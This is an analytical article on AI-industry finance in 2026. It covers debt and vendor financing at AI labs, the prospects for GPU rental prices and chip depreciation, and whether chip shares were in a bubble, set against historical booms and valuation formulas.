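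Lenders have started to distinguish between safe and risky borrowers. The data-centre company Lambda obtained a $1 billion loan for GPUs in October, with a fairly good credit rating, while yields on some bonds from CoreWeave, a larger rival, rose above 15 per cent. Patience thinks lenders mainly look for borrowers with a creditworthy customer under contract, and finds that reassuring. It is less reassuring when the customer is an AI lab, because a lab can look creditworthy while its revenue is growing. A fall in demand that stopped the lab paying would also leave fewer customers to replace it.

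CoreWeave hopes to borrow from insurance companies, whose capital its co-founder Brannin McBee called "unlimited". If many insurers lent to the industry, losses on data centres could reach companies that hold ordinary people's savings. Outsiders can also find it hard to see who would lose money. In June, Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* mentioned a reported chip lease of about $36 billion that did not appear on Anthropic's balance sheet and that banks were dividing among lenders.

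Some suppliers also invest in the labs that buy from them. Suppose a cloud company buys $10 billion of shares in a lab, which spends the money renting the cloud company's chips. The cloud company reports $10 billion of sales and owns a stake in the lab, but its own cash has paid for those sales. The investment is sensible if the lab goes on to win paying customers of its own, but if the lab fails, the cloud company loses the stake and the customer.

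Microsoft is a large shareholder in OpenAI and received close to half of the $34 billion that OpenAI spent in 2025. Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic and also supply its computing power. According to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026), their deals include some protection: Amazon's stake cannot exceed 12 per cent, and Google can make $30 billion of funding depend on Anthropic's revenue. Google's condition limits its losses, but it also means Anthropic could lose the funding when revenue disappoints and it needs the money.

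The chip designer Broadcom has a different arrangement, in which notes worth $42 billion cover Anthropic's chip rent and the 9 per cent interest is added to the debt instead of being paid in cash. If Anthropic owed the full amount and repaid nothing for five years, the debt would grow to almost $65 billion. Such a deal gives a fast-growing company time to earn the money, but it also makes the company's cash position look healthier in the early years than its costs would suggest.

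Despite these links, the industry has real customers, such as the law firm that pays for contract summaries, and Anthropic had $33.2 billion of revenue in nine months. But a supplier that lends to a lab or owns part of it has an interest in keeping the lab in business, so chip orders may stay high for some time after customers' demand weakens.

### The case for optimism

Anthropic's record is the best reason to think it will be able to pay. It reportedly told investors to expect revenue of $10.9 billion and an operating profit of $559 million in the second quarter, according to Augment, and it beat both figures. Its revenue was $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025, and a year later its annualised revenue was almost $70 billion. The 2025 figure would therefore have been a poor guide to whether it could pay a computing bill of $70 billion a year.

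Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, is among the optimists. He notes that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it, so it had used very little of its investors' money. He attributes the slower growth in the third quarter partly to problems that may pass. Customers disliked several versions of Anthropic's Opus model, some worried about how long the company kept their data when they used Fable, and OpenAI released a strong competitor. He thinks growth probably picked up again in the fourth quarter.

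Anthropic's use of expensive short-term computing also suggests strong demand. A company with idle chips would not rent more at a premium, so Anthropic almost certainly had too little capacity in the third quarter. But part of that demand came from its own research, which no customer pays for directly.

The most ambitious argument for optimism is about what models can now do. Much of the labs' past revenue came from models that answered questions and helped to write code. By the spring of 2026, agents at Citadel were doing research in hours that had taken specialists weeks. In December Anthropic posted a short paper in which its model Claude settled the invariant subspace problem, a question in mathematics that had been open for decades, as Matemáticas y sus fronteras (2026) reported in *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?*

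A lab that sells work of this quality can compete for the money companies spend on salaries, which is far more than they spend on software. The $232 billion in the middle row of the table equals the pay of about 1.5 million specialists earning $150,000 a year, a small part of the world's skilled workforce. Models may also speed up the development of their successors, which Mowshowitz describes as the core of Anthropic's business plan. If that works, revenue from 2025 and 2026 may be a very poor guide to revenue in 2029.

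This argument is plausible, and an investor who dismissed it a year ago would have been badly wrong about Anthropic's growth. But a model's maker may not be able to charge much for everything the model can do. A proof in pure mathematics, for example, earns a lab prestige but very little money. Ramp looked at what businesses spent on Anthropic's models in August and found that the most expensive one accounted for only 11 per cent. The optimists need to show that companies will pay high prices for research-level work in large quantities, and that more of the revenue will come from customers who cannot easily leave.

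They also need to show that a lab can keep its lead long enough to profit from it. AT&T finds that open-weight models are six to ten months behind the best ones. If a lab can charge a high price for a new ability for less than a year before a cheap model matches it, the lab has to keep producing new ones, while some of its computing contracts run until 2045. Faster progress doesn't necessarily help, because rivals and open-weight developers benefit from it too. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic warns that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to use AI to improve its own models. Some of its spending is therefore needed just to keep up, and labs that fall behind will still have to pay their bills.

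Anthropic's fourth-quarter revenue will be an early test of how quickly its growth is slowing. About $21 billion would fit the path on which growth halves every quarter, and about $23 billion would fit the path on which it slows more gradually. Those results are close, but if growth stayed on these paths, Anthropic's yearly revenue would end up at about $105 billion on the first and $245 billion on the second.

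## What happens to AI chips' earnings if too many are built?

If companies build too many AI chips, rents could fall by much more than the size of the surplus, because an owner who has already paid for a chip gains from renting it out at any price above its running cost. Griffin's comparison with airlines is right on this point. But there was no general glut in late 2026. Rents for several Nvidia chips fell 9 to 24 per cent that autumn, but from very high levels, and large clusters with fast connections were still scarce. Griffin's doubt about ageing chips is harder to dismiss, because the best evidence that old chips keep earning money comes from a year of shortage.

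### Why rents can collapse

Once an airline has decided to fly, it pays for the plane, the crew and most of the fuel whether or not every seat is full. The extra cost of carrying one more passenger, which economists call the marginal cost, is very small, so a $20 fare is better for the airline than an empty seat. If several airlines have empty seats on the same route, they undercut one another, and fares can fall below what the airlines need to pay for their planes.

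Renting out computing power works in much the same way, because an hour when a chip sits idle can't be sold later. In a hypothetical example, a chip costs $40,000, its owner rents it out for 8,000 hours a year (about 91 per cent of the time), and running costs, including electricity, are $0.50 an hour.

| Rent per hour | Yearly income after running costs | Years to repay $40,000 |
|---|---|---|
| $3.00 | $20,000 | 2 |
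| $2.00 | $12,000 | 3.3 |
| $1.00 | $4,000 | 10 |
| $0.60 | $800 | 50 |

When the rent falls from $3 to $1, the owner takes five times as long to recover the purchase price. The owner probably regrets buying the chip at that point, but $4,000 a year is still better than nothing. Switching the chip off makes sense only if the rent falls below $0.50. Low rents therefore take very few chips off the market, and rents can stay low until demand catches up or old chips wear out. According to 龙, Griffin said such a collapse would overturn all the assumptions that investors rely on today.

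Chip owners are in one way more exposed to low prices than airlines, because they save much less by shutting down. If fares stay low, an airline can cancel a flight and save the fuel and the crew's wages. Switching off a chip mainly saves power, and Dylan Patel, founder of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, told the technology talk show TBPN that power makes up less than 10 per cent of the cost of a cluster, a group of chips that work together.

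### What softens the fall

Many customers rent chips on contracts that last for years, which gives the chips' owners some protection if prices fall. A customer who has agreed to pay $3 an hour until 2029 keeps paying it even if new customers pay $1. In April 2026, some companies were so anxious to secure chips that they paid more than the current rate for long contracts, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

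But a long contract may only move the loss to someone else. A tenant who has rented too many chips pays about the same whether or not they are used, so it gains by subletting the spare ones at almost any price. In December, The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* reported that brokers had seen AI startups in this position. Such tenants might undercut the chips' owners, who need a price that at least covers their running costs.

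Customers can also leave some computing contracts. Anthropic, for example, can leave its $44.6 billion contract with Nscale without liability if Nscale delivers late, according to *AI芯片越造越多，数据中心电却不够用* (卜, 2026), a Wallstreetcn summary of a Bloomberg column by Chris Bryant.

A shortage of electricity can also keep rents from falling, because chips without power do not add to the supply available to rent. Morgan Stanley forecasts that in 2028 American data-centre developers will lack about a third of the power that newly sold chips would need. Builders had not yet started half of the large data-centre projects announced in 2026, and AI companies owned nearly $350 billion of assets that were not yet in use.

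This helps owners whose data centres already have power and hurts owners of chips still waiting for it, which get older without earning anything. It could also shorten the lives of chips already in use. The research firm BloombergNEF suggests replacing old chips in existing data centres with new ones that do more computing with the same electricity. Owners could then replace an old chip even while its rent still covered its running costs.

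Chips also differ from one another much more than airline seats do. To train a large model, a lab needs thousands of chips with very fast connections between them, while a company running a small model may need only a few. A chip's usefulness also depends on the software it runs. 龙 reports in *SemiAnalysis创始人：推理或超越石油成全球最大市场* that, according to Patel, DeepSeek's models run very well on the Nvidia chips they were designed for and badly on Google's TPUs. So there can be a glut of one kind of chip and a shortage of another at the same time.

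Elon Musk described such a split in December, saying that rents for large clusters with fast links were rising sharply while smaller systems without such links were getting cheaper, according to EconoTimes' *Musk Says Large, High-Speed GPU Cluster Rents Rise* (2026). His company SpaceX rents out large clusters, so he has an interest in calling them scarce.

### The fibre that nobody used

Griffin's example is the optical fibre that telecoms companies laid in the late 1990s. Optical fibre carries data as pulses of light through thin strands of glass, and engineers call an unused strand "dark". The companies expected internet traffic to grow enormously, and industry executives often said it was doubling every 100 days. *The Size and Growth Rate of the Internet* (Coffman and Odlyzko, 1998) found that it was doubling about once a year.

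Over three years, traffic that doubles every 100 days grows almost 2,000-fold, while traffic that doubles every year grows eightfold. Companies laid tens of millions of miles of fibre in the United States alone. In 2001, analysts commonly estimated that less than 5 per cent of the capacity on long-distance routes was in use, though such estimates are rough because a fibre's capacity depends on the equipment at each end. Wholesale prices on major routes fell by around 90 per cent within a few years.

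Fibre capacity also multiplied without more digging, because engineers learned to send many colours of light through one strand, each carrying its own data. AI is becoming more efficient in a similar way, and Patel estimates that the cost of running a model of a given quality falls about 60-fold a year because of better chips, software and model design. If a lab can answer ten times as many questions with the same chips, it needs new customers or harder tasks to keep them all in use.

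The comparison with fibre exaggerates the danger in one respect. Digging the trench accounts for most of the cost of a fibre route, and extra strands add little, so companies deliberately laid more than they needed. Each additional AI chip, however, costs tens of thousands of dollars, so a company may order too many but is very unlikely to buy 20 times as many as it can use.

Chips also become outdated much faster than optical fibre. Unused fibre could stay in the ground for years until traffic caught up, but a chip left unused for three years has to compete with much better ones. This makes a surplus of chips more costly for its owners but probably shorter. If demand doubles every year and companies stop installing chips, a 25 per cent surplus disappears in about four months. In practice, new chips would keep arriving for a while because buyers order well in advance.

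How far rents fall also depends on how much more computing customers buy when it gets cheaper. Suppose owners install 25 per cent more chips than customers want at the current rent. If a 1 per cent cut in rent raises use by half a per cent, the rent has to fall by about 36 per cent before all the chips are busy, and the owners' total income drops by 20 per cent. If the same cut raises use by 2 per cent, the rent has to fall by about 11 per cent, and total income rises by 12 per cent.

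Optimists about AI expect something like the second case. They often call it the Jevons paradox, after the 19th-century economist William Stanley Jevons, who argued that using coal more efficiently would lead people to burn more of it. The evidence from 2026 is mixed. *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) reports that use of AI surged as token prices fell, but growth in spending slowed sharply. Ara Kharazian, an economist at Ramp, told Phillips that the companies that use AI most were slowing their spending fastest.

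Slower growth in spending is a bad sign for anyone who expects cheaper AI always to bring in more money, but spending is still growing. Models also improved during the year, so nobody can tell how much of the extra use came from lower prices.

### What happened to rents in 2026

AI computing has no single market price. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that in mid-October the rent for Nvidia's H100 chip was $2.74 an hour in an index of actual deals, while the median advertised rent was $3.53. Figures from different sources are hard to compare, so a trend within one index is a better guide. The H100 and H200 belong to Nvidia's Hopper generation, which followed the A100 of 2020. The B200 and B300 belong to the newer Blackwell generation.

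Chip rents had been falling for about two years before 2026. An H100 rented for $6.62 an hour in late 2023 and $2.83 in February 2026, according to SemiAnalysis figures cited by the consultancy IntuitionLabs. The cheapest rental offers for the B200, which sold for around $50,000 when it came out in late 2024, fell from about $3.20 an hour in early 2025 to $2.80 that September, according to *Depreciation* (2025), a blog post that draws on the Financial Times. The big cloud companies hardly changed their prices in that period, but smaller rivals pulled the average down, which fits Griffin's account of owners undercutting one another.

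Then demand jumped. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* described how hard it was to rent a cluster that spring. Carmen Li, whose company Silicon Data tracks rents, said in theCUBE's *Carmen Li, Silicon Data & Compute Exchange* that prices for the A100, H100 and B200 had all risen 15 to 20 per cent since January at smaller cloud companies. An index from the firm Ornn showed a far steeper rise for the B200, one of the newest chips, from $2.31 an hour in early March to $4.95 six weeks later.

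Supply was slow to respond. Big cloud companies had reserved Blackwell production until the middle of the year, which left other buyers competing for H100s, according to *Why Blackwell Didn’t Ease the H100 Market*, a blog post from a company that lends against GPUs. Even Anthropic ran short and made subscribers use up their allowances faster at busy times of day, as Alderson (2026) described in June in *xAI is looking more like a datacentre REIT than a frontier lab*.

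Talk of a surplus began in July, when Meta said it would sell computing power it wasn't using. Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX, was already renting out some of its own. Andrew Feldman, who runs the chipmaker Cerebras, called these isolated cases, according to 赵's *高管们驳斥算力过剩论*. The head of Lumentum, which makes optical parts for data centres, said its orders filled the next five years. Suppliers know their order books well, but orders reflect what customers expected to need, and in a glut those expectations turn out to be too high.

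For months there was little evidence of a surplus, according to The Information's *AI Stocks' Big Worry*. That changed in late November, when SemiAnalysis told clients it saw signs of "a broader pricing cooldown". Parekh collected the main signs in a post about SpaceX's chip rentals.

| Chip | Change in rent by late November |
|---|---|
| B300, actual deals | Down 24% since mid-October |
| H200, actual deals | Down 16% since early November |
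| B200, actual deals | Down about 9% since early November |
| SpaceX's small Blackwell clusters, asking price | From $15.00–$15.50 an hour to $10–$12 |

SpaceX's new asking price is about what large customers such as Google already paid, so the cut mostly removed a premium small customers had been paying. The discount on its older chips is more worrying for chip owners. Anthropic decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 H200s, and SpaceX offered them to new tenants from early 2027 at about $5 an hour each, 23 per cent below the market rate. If rented for 8,000 hours a year, those chips would bring in $2 billion annually, compared with $2.6 billion at the market rate.

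Sellers of new hardware were struggling too. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a "sudden overhang of supply".

### Shortage or glut?

In early December the shortage was easing, and some places had a surplus of older chips and small clusters. In a glut of the kind Griffin described, rents would fall towards running costs. But SpaceX was still asking $5 an hour for its H200s, ten times the running cost in the invented example, and the B200's rent was still 48 per cent higher than in late August, according to Parekh.

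But supply is growing fast. The research group Epoch AI estimates in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026) that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Its *Agentic inference capacity grew 4.6× in a year* (2026) estimates that capacity to run AI agents grew even faster, 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, though the group expects that pace to slow. If the price of computing stays constant, demand has to grow as fast as supply to keep all these chips in use.

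JPMorgan estimated in June that manufacturers would ship 16.3 million AI chips in 2026 and 23.3 million in 2027, up from 10.1 million in 2025. New American rules that stop Chinese companies from using advanced chips through data centres in South-East Asia may also divert some of those chips to American customers.

Patel thinks computing power will stay scarce because each new model can do so many more useful tasks that demand always grows faster than the supply of chips. This fit the spring of 2026, when B200 rents doubled within weeks. But "always" is a strong claim, and customers have to be willing to pay for those new tasks. Patel's own firm, SemiAnalysis, reported the November cooldown four months after his prediction.

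Phillips sees a different danger in labs paying more for chips while earning less per token. From late August to late November, B200 rents rose by 48 per cent and Anthropic's token prices fell by 49 per cent. To earn the same margin on a B200, a lab would have to produce about 2.9 times as many tokens per hour. Patel estimates that costs fall 60-fold a year, which would mean about a 2.8-fold fall in three months, almost enough to make up the difference. But his estimate compares models of equal quality on well-tuned systems, and labs also devote computing power to better models that need more of it.

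### What old chips are worth

Griffin's other doubt about hardware concerns its useful life, the number of years a company expects an asset to earn money. Accountants spread the asset's cost over those years, a practice called depreciation. A company that expects a $40,000 chip to last six years records a cost of $6,667 a year, compared with $10,000 a year if it expects the chip to last four.

Suppose the chip earns $20,000 a year after running costs. The yearly profit is $13,333 if the company assumes the chip will last six years and $10,000 if it assumes four, so the longer assumption makes the company look a third more profitable for the first four years. Total profit over six years is $80,000 either way, because a company that assumed four years records no further cost for the chip in years five and six. But if the chip stops earning after four years, a company that assumed six still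 has $13,333 of the chip's cost left in its accounts and has to record it as a loss.

None of this changes how much cash the company has, since it paid $40,000 at the start. Griffin questions how much cash a chip will bring in later, especially in years seven to nine.

Income from those distant years can be worth over a quarter of the chip's purchase price. If the chip in the example rents for $1.50 an hour in years seven to nine, it earns $8,000 a year. At a discount rate of 10 per cent a year, that income is worth about $4,100 today for year seven, $3,700 for year eight and $3,400 for year nine, or about $11,200 in total. If the rent is $1.00 instead, the three years are worth only $5,600, and at $0.50 they are worth nothing. Someone buying a chip in 2026 has to guess rents for 2033 to 2035, when Nvidia will probably have released several newer chips to replace it.

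### The dispute over the accounts

Michael Burry, an investor known for betting against American mortgages before the 2008 financial crisis, brought this question to wide attention in November 2025, when he accused the cloud giants of inflating their profits by overestimating how long their chips would last. He estimated that they would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. Companies had raised the assumed life of their equipment from between three and five years to as many as six, while Nvidia was releasing new products every two or three years, as Jordan Nanos of SemiAnalysis discussed on TBPN that month.

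*Depreciation* quotes The Economist's list of the changes, which apply to servers in general.

| Company | Change in useful life | Year |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Four years to six | 2022 |
| Alphabet | Four years to six | 2023 |
| Amazon | Five years to six | 2024 |
| Oracle | Five years to six | 2024 |
| Meta | Five years to five and a half | 2025 |

In 2025, Amazon went back to depreciating some equipment over five years, which it expected to reduce that year's operating profit by $700 million, or about 1 per cent.

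The dates weaken the suggestion that companies lengthened these lives to hide the cost of AI. Microsoft made its change before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and Alphabet followed a few months later, when most of their servers contained ordinary processors. But a life that suits an ordinary server may be too long for an AI chip, and Amazon's reversal suggests that it came to doubt the longer life.

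The effect on earnings and market value depends heavily on the chips' true useful life. Barclays estimated that higher depreciation would cut earnings per share at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta by 5 to 10 per cent. The Economist calculated that a three-year life would cut the combined market value of the five companies in the table by $780 billion, and a two-year life by $1.6 trillion. It assumed that investors would keep paying the same price for each dollar of reported profit. Investors who already look at cash flow wouldn't need to change their valuations as much.

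Two or three years now looks like too short an estimate of an AI chip's useful life. In March 2025 Nvidia's Jensen Huang said of the company's older chips that "when Blackwell starts shipping in volume, you couldn't give Hoppers away." Blackwell has since shipped in volume, but the H100, a Hopper chip released in 2022, still rented for $2.74 an hour in October 2026. With the running costs and hours of the invented example, it would earn almost $18,000 a year. In July 2025 the short-seller Jim Chanos said that most of Meta's profits were materially overstated if its chips lasted only two or three years. Rents since then have made such a short life much less likely.

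Lenders face a harder problem than shareholders, because they might have to sell the chips in a hurry. In *Depreciation*'s example, a borrower stops paying after one year. A lender that assumed a five-year life would value the chips at 80 per cent of their original price, but with a new generation about to arrive, buyers might offer only 20 per cent. The 20 per cent figure is the blogger's guess, and the shortage of 2026 would have produced much better offers. But SemiAnalysis noted in July that most banks still knew little about the computing market.

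### Why old chips still rent well

Companies that rent out chips say critics underestimate how long old chips keep earning money. In *Capital, Not Compute, is the Real AI Bottleneck*, a sponsored piece in The Information, Nick Robbins of CoreWeave said that Nvidia's V100 and A100, which came out in 2017 and 2020, still earn strong returns well beyond their expected lives. He said their prices suggest that they will be in demand "for a very, very long time". Robbins gave no figures, and CoreWeave borrows against its chips, so it needs lenders to believe that they hold their value.

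He might be right, because a lab that needs the best chips to train its next model can pass the old ones to someone with easier work, such as running a small model that sorts customer emails. The 50,000 H200s that Anthropic gave up may be reused this way. Physical wear doesn't seem to be the main limit on a chip's useful life either. Patel told TBPN that 10 to 15 per cent of Blackwell chips fail within two weeks of being switched on, but the industry knows how to fix these early faults, and they are weak evidence of how reliable a chip will be in its sixth year.

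Griffin accepts that old chips earn high rents today but doubts that this will last. Rents are probably high because chips are scarce. A customer who can't get a new chip will rent an old one, and the most it makes sense to pay depends on the new chip's price and how much more work the new chip does than the old one.

A glut of new chips can end the useful life of old ones that still work perfectly. Suppose a new chip does four times as much work per hour as an old one and rents for $8 an hour. A customer who could use either would pay up to $2 an hour for the old one. If a glut pushes the new chip's rent down to $3, the old one is worth at most $0.75. If the next generation also rents for $3 but does ten times as much work as the old chip, the old chip is worth at most $0.30. That is less than its running cost, so its owner should switch it off.

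Li's figures support Griffin here. The A100's rent rose by 15 to 20 per cent in 2026, although the chip was six years old and better ones had been on sale for years. A chip doesn't do more work as it ages, so the increase must have come from the market. In the previous two years, as supply caught up with demand, the H100's rent fell by more than half.

Old chips could still be worth something, because demand may keep growing fast enough to use them, as it did in 2026, and the easy work they can do is also growing. CoreWeave and Griffin could both be right. If the chip in the example rents for $1 an hour in its seventh to ninth years, it will still have customers and cover its running costs, but a buyer who had counted on $1.50 would have paid about $5,600 too much for it.

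## Do market prices in late 2026 show a bubble?

Market prices in late 2026 suggest that AI chip shares were in a bubble that summer, but the evidence is too weak to support "almost certainly", and it is weaker still for AI as a whole. Chip shares more than doubled in the first half of the year, then lost over a third of their value by early December. In the past, industries whose shares rose this fast crashed slightly more often than not. But much of the autumn's bad news was new, so the fall may not mean that summer prices were too high. At the end of November, Nvidia's shares cost only about 14 times its yearly profit, while the most admired technology shares in 2000 cost more than 100 times.

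### Why a bubble is hard to prove

If a share's income grows at a steady rate for ever, adding up all the discounted payments gives a short formula for its fundamental value:

price = next year's income ÷ (discount rate − growth rate)

The discount rate is the yearly return investors demand for waiting and taking the risk. Suppose they demand 9 per cent and expect income to grow by 6 per cent a year. The gap is 3 percentage points, so the justified price is about 33 times next year's income. If they lower their growth forecast to 5 per cent, the gap widens to 4 points and the justified price falls by a quarter, to 25 times income, even though the company's earnings have not yet fallen. Raising the discount rate from 9 to 10 per cent has the same effect, which is why higher interest rates lower the value of shares whose profits lie far ahead.

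Nobody can observe the growth rate investors expect, and it takes years to learn whether it was reasonable, so a high price can reflect either well-founded hope or a mistake. Analysts' estimates also swing widely. In mid-November the bank HSBC cut its price target for Nvidia, the price it expects the shares to reach, from $360 to $170, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close mixed as chip sell-off deepens* (2026). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had just resigned. A few days later the company reported that its revenue had doubled in a year.

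Eugene Fama, who shared the 2013 Nobel prize in economics, calls "bubble" a treacherous word. He defines it as an "irrational strong price increase that implies a predictable strong decline". By that definition, anyone who calls something a bubble must be able to predict its end, and Fama says no statistical method has done this. Griffin's remark would not satisfy him, because Griffin gave neither a date nor a size for the fall.

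### How earlier booms ended

Greenwood, Shleifer and You (2018) tested Fama's objection in *Bubbles for Fama*. They sorted American companies into 48 industries and looked for every case between 1928 and 2012 in which an industry's shares had at least doubled in two years and beaten the market by at least 100 percentage points. They also required a good five-year return, to leave out industries that were only recovering from a slump. They found 40 cases, including carmakers in 1928 and software companies in 1999.

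They defined a crash as a fall of 40 per cent or more, starting at any point in the two years after an industry first qualified. By this measure 21 of the 40 industries crashed.

| | Average return after one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| 21 industries that crashed | −5% | −42% |
| 19 industries that did not | +21% | +46% |
| All 40 | +7% | 0% |

Fama was right about average returns. Someone who bought all 40 industries would have roughly broken even over two years, because gains in some offset losses in others. The rest of the stock market did no better, but safe government bills returned about 10 percentage points more.

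But crashes were partly predictable. After an industry had beaten the market by 50 percentage points, the chance of a crash was 20 per cent. The chance rose to 53 per cent after a lead of 100 points and 80 per cent after 150. Data from other countries gave a similar result, with 53 crashes after 107 booms.

The timing of a crash was much harder to predict. In the industries that crashed, prices first rose by another 30 per cent on average and peaked about six months after the industry qualified. Computer hardware shares qualified in March 1999, doubled again over the next 12 months, and a year later were 32 per cent below their March 1999 price. An investor who bet against them when they qualified was right about the fall but could easily have run out of money before it came. Health-care shares qualified in 1978 and then rose by more than 65 per cent a year for three years.

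Greenwood and colleagues also found that booms were more likely to end badly if prices had accelerated, volatility had risen, companies had issued many new shares, and newer companies had outperformed older ones. Fast sales growth did not help distinguish the booms that ended badly from the others in the American data.

The sample is small, and its cases overlap. Eight of the 21 crashes come from the two booms that ended in 1929 and 2000. Odds such as 53 per cent are therefore less precise than they look.

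### Do AI shares meet the threshold?

Chip share prices do show a bubble. The usual measure is the PHLX Semiconductor Index, which tracks large chip companies listed in the United States. It rose from 7,083 at the end of 2025 to a record 14,635 on 22 June 2026 (Ehsan, 2026, *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month*), a gain of 107 per cent in less than six months.

The index stood at about 5,500 in June 2024, so its two-year gain was around 165 per cent. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, gained at most about 45 per cent between June 2024 and its record in October 2026. Chip shares had therefore beaten the market by about 120 percentage points or more, and the historical chance of a crash after such a lead is between 53 and 80 per cent.

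The index had not quite crashed by the end of November under Greenwood and colleagues' method, which uses monthly returns. It was then 35.5 per cent below its June record, but it had been lower earlier in the month. On 20 November it stood at 8,946.81 when it was down 5 per cent during trading, according to 每日经济新闻's *美股再次走弱 费城半导体指数跌幅扩大至5%* (2026), and it finished the day down 10.7 per cent. That implies a close of about 8,400, or 43 per cent below the record, which would count as a crash if the method used daily closes.

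Some of the warning signs were present too. Prices had accelerated, and companies were issuing many shares, including in record sales by SpaceX and Anthropic, although neither company's main business is selling chips. Nvidia's doubling revenue is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because sales growth did little to help identify the safe booms.

AI as a whole does not meet the threshold. The Nasdaq Composite, which is full of technology companies and includes most of the cloud giants, did not come close to doubling in two years. By 20 November it was down for the year, while the chip index was still up by almost a fifth. If there was a bubble, these figures suggest it was a partial one, which is also what Griffin said, according to 龙's Chinese report of the interview.

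A price can also crash without having been a bubble. Suppose a small company is testing a single drug, and the trial has even odds of success. The company will be worth $200 million if the trial succeeds and nothing if it fails, so a fair price is about $100 million. Half of all such companies will crash, but investors who paid $100 million did not overpay. Chip shares in June may have been a bet of this kind, with a large payoff if demand for AI kept growing and a heavy loss if it did not. Such bets would produce high odds of a crash and ordinary average returns.

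### Statistical tests for bubbles

Economists have also tried to detect bubbles from the pattern of prices alone. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026) sets out the most common method. Its core is a regression, slightly simplified here:

change in price = α + β × previous price + effects of recent changes + random error

If β is zero, the price doesn't help predict its next change, but if β is above zero, a higher price tends to be followed by a bigger rise. With a β of 0.02, for example, a share at $100 tends to gain $2 in the next period, and a share at $200 tends to gain $4. Economists call such growth explosive. They repeat the regression over many stretches of time with different start and end dates, and look for the one with the strongest evidence of explosive growth.

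Basele and colleagues used this kind of test in 2025 on the "Magnificent Seven", the largest American technology companies. *Technology Fundamentals and False Bubble Detection* (2026) extends the test to early 2026. It reports explosive behaviour in Nvidia, Microsoft, Alphabet and Tesla, but not in Amazon, Meta or Apple. Nvidia's result was by far the strongest, with a score of 4.155 against the 2.657 needed for statistical significance at the 1 per cent level.

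*Is There an AI Bubble?* (2026) uses a different version of the test, which allows only one bubble per stock. It dates Nvidia's bubble from November 2023 to September 2024. It also identifies bubbles still under way in the chip manufacturer TSMC, from September 2025, and in the memory maker Micron, from October 2025. The bubbles it finds in Broadcom, Palantir and the equipment maker ASML were shorter and weaker.

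These dates are hard to reconcile. In *Technology Fundamentals and False Bubble Detection*, Nvidia's explosive episodes run from January 2024 to the end of the data in early 2026, more than a year after the bubble ended according to the other test. Microsoft's run almost without a break from February 2019, nearly four years before ChatGPT came out, so AI can hardly explain all of them. No collapse followed the supposed end of Nvidia's bubble in September 2024. Its shares cost about $120 then and $152.55 at the end of November 2026, even after their worst month in more than four years.

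A deeper problem with the tests is that a company's income can grow explosively too. Nvidia's revenue more than doubled in the year to its latest quarter. A share price that doubles along with revenue will test as explosive even if it is fair, as *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* acknowledges. The tests are therefore useful for identifying which shares rose unusually fast, but not for determining whether they rose too far.

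### How prices compare with 2000

A more direct approach is to compare prices with profits. The table does this for late 2026 and March 2000, when the dot-com boom peaked. The figures for the S&P 500 are rough. The 2026 ratio uses third-quarter profits multiplied by four, assuming they grew 31 per cent from about $70 a share a year earlier. That growth rate comes from 中财网's *OpenAI收入增长停滞 AI芯片股领跌美股市场* (2026).

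| | March 2000 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500, price relative to yearly profit | about 25 times expected profit | about 20 times |
| Leading hardware supplier | Cisco, more than 100 times | Nvidia, about 14 times |
| Ten largest companies' share of the S&P 500 | about 27% | about 40% (late 2025) |

Nvidia, the most striking case, earned an adjusted $2.68 a share in its latest quarter, on revenue of $115.8 billion, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks end mixed as Nvidia's post-earnings rally fizzles* (2026). At that rate it would earn $10.72 a share in a year. Its share price was 14 times that amount at the end of November, down from about 19 times at the end of October, before the worst of the fall. Cisco, which sold the equipment that carried internet traffic, was in a similar position in 2000, but its shares cost several times as much relative to earnings.

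The formula also gives the growth rate that a price implies. If investors demand a return of 9 per cent a year and Nvidia could pay out all its profit, a price of 14 times profit implies growth of only about 2 per cent a year, which investors could expect without believing in an AI revolution.

But a low ratio is reassuring only if the profit lasts. Chipmakers often look cheapest when their customers are buying most, because profits are then at their highest. If Nvidia's profit fell by half, a buyer at $152.55 would have paid 28 times the lower profit. So a bubble could be inflating Nvidia's profits even if its share price isn't high relative to them. The kind of chip glut Griffin described would cut Nvidia's orders, which depend on cloud giants and AI labs that are spending far more than they earn from AI.

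The profit figure is in some doubt. Nvidia's shares fell 14 per cent on 20 November after reports that the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American market regulator, was examining its accounting, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks plunge as AI rout deepens* (2026). In December Nvidia said it would be several days late with its quarterly filing. Neither event proves a misstatement. Thomas Hayes of the investment firm Great Hill Capital raised a related worry when Huang resigned, saying that Nvidia's practice of lending to customers and guaranteeing their debts was over. Telecoms equipment makers lent to their customers in the late 1990s and lost much of that revenue when those customers failed.

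Anthropic resembles a dot-com company more closely, since investors are paying mainly for future growth. At $120 a share in early December, it was worth about $2.2 trillion, or 32 times its annualised revenue. If investors want a return of 9 per cent a year and will pay 25 times profit in five years' time, Anthropic would by then have to earn about $135 billion a year. With a profit margin of 25 per cent, that would take about $540 billion in revenue, eight times the present level, or growth of 52 per cent a year for five years.

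That would be fast growth, but Anthropic's revenue grew about 12-fold in the year to September. *Bruising sell-off in artificial intelligence stocks continued* (Troise and Veiga, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares had closed at $88.30 on 20 November, a price that required growth of about 43 per cent a year. Investors then behaved as though they had raised their five-year growth forecast by nine percentage points in less than two weeks. Prices that depend on such distant guesses can be far too high or far too low without anyone being able to show it.

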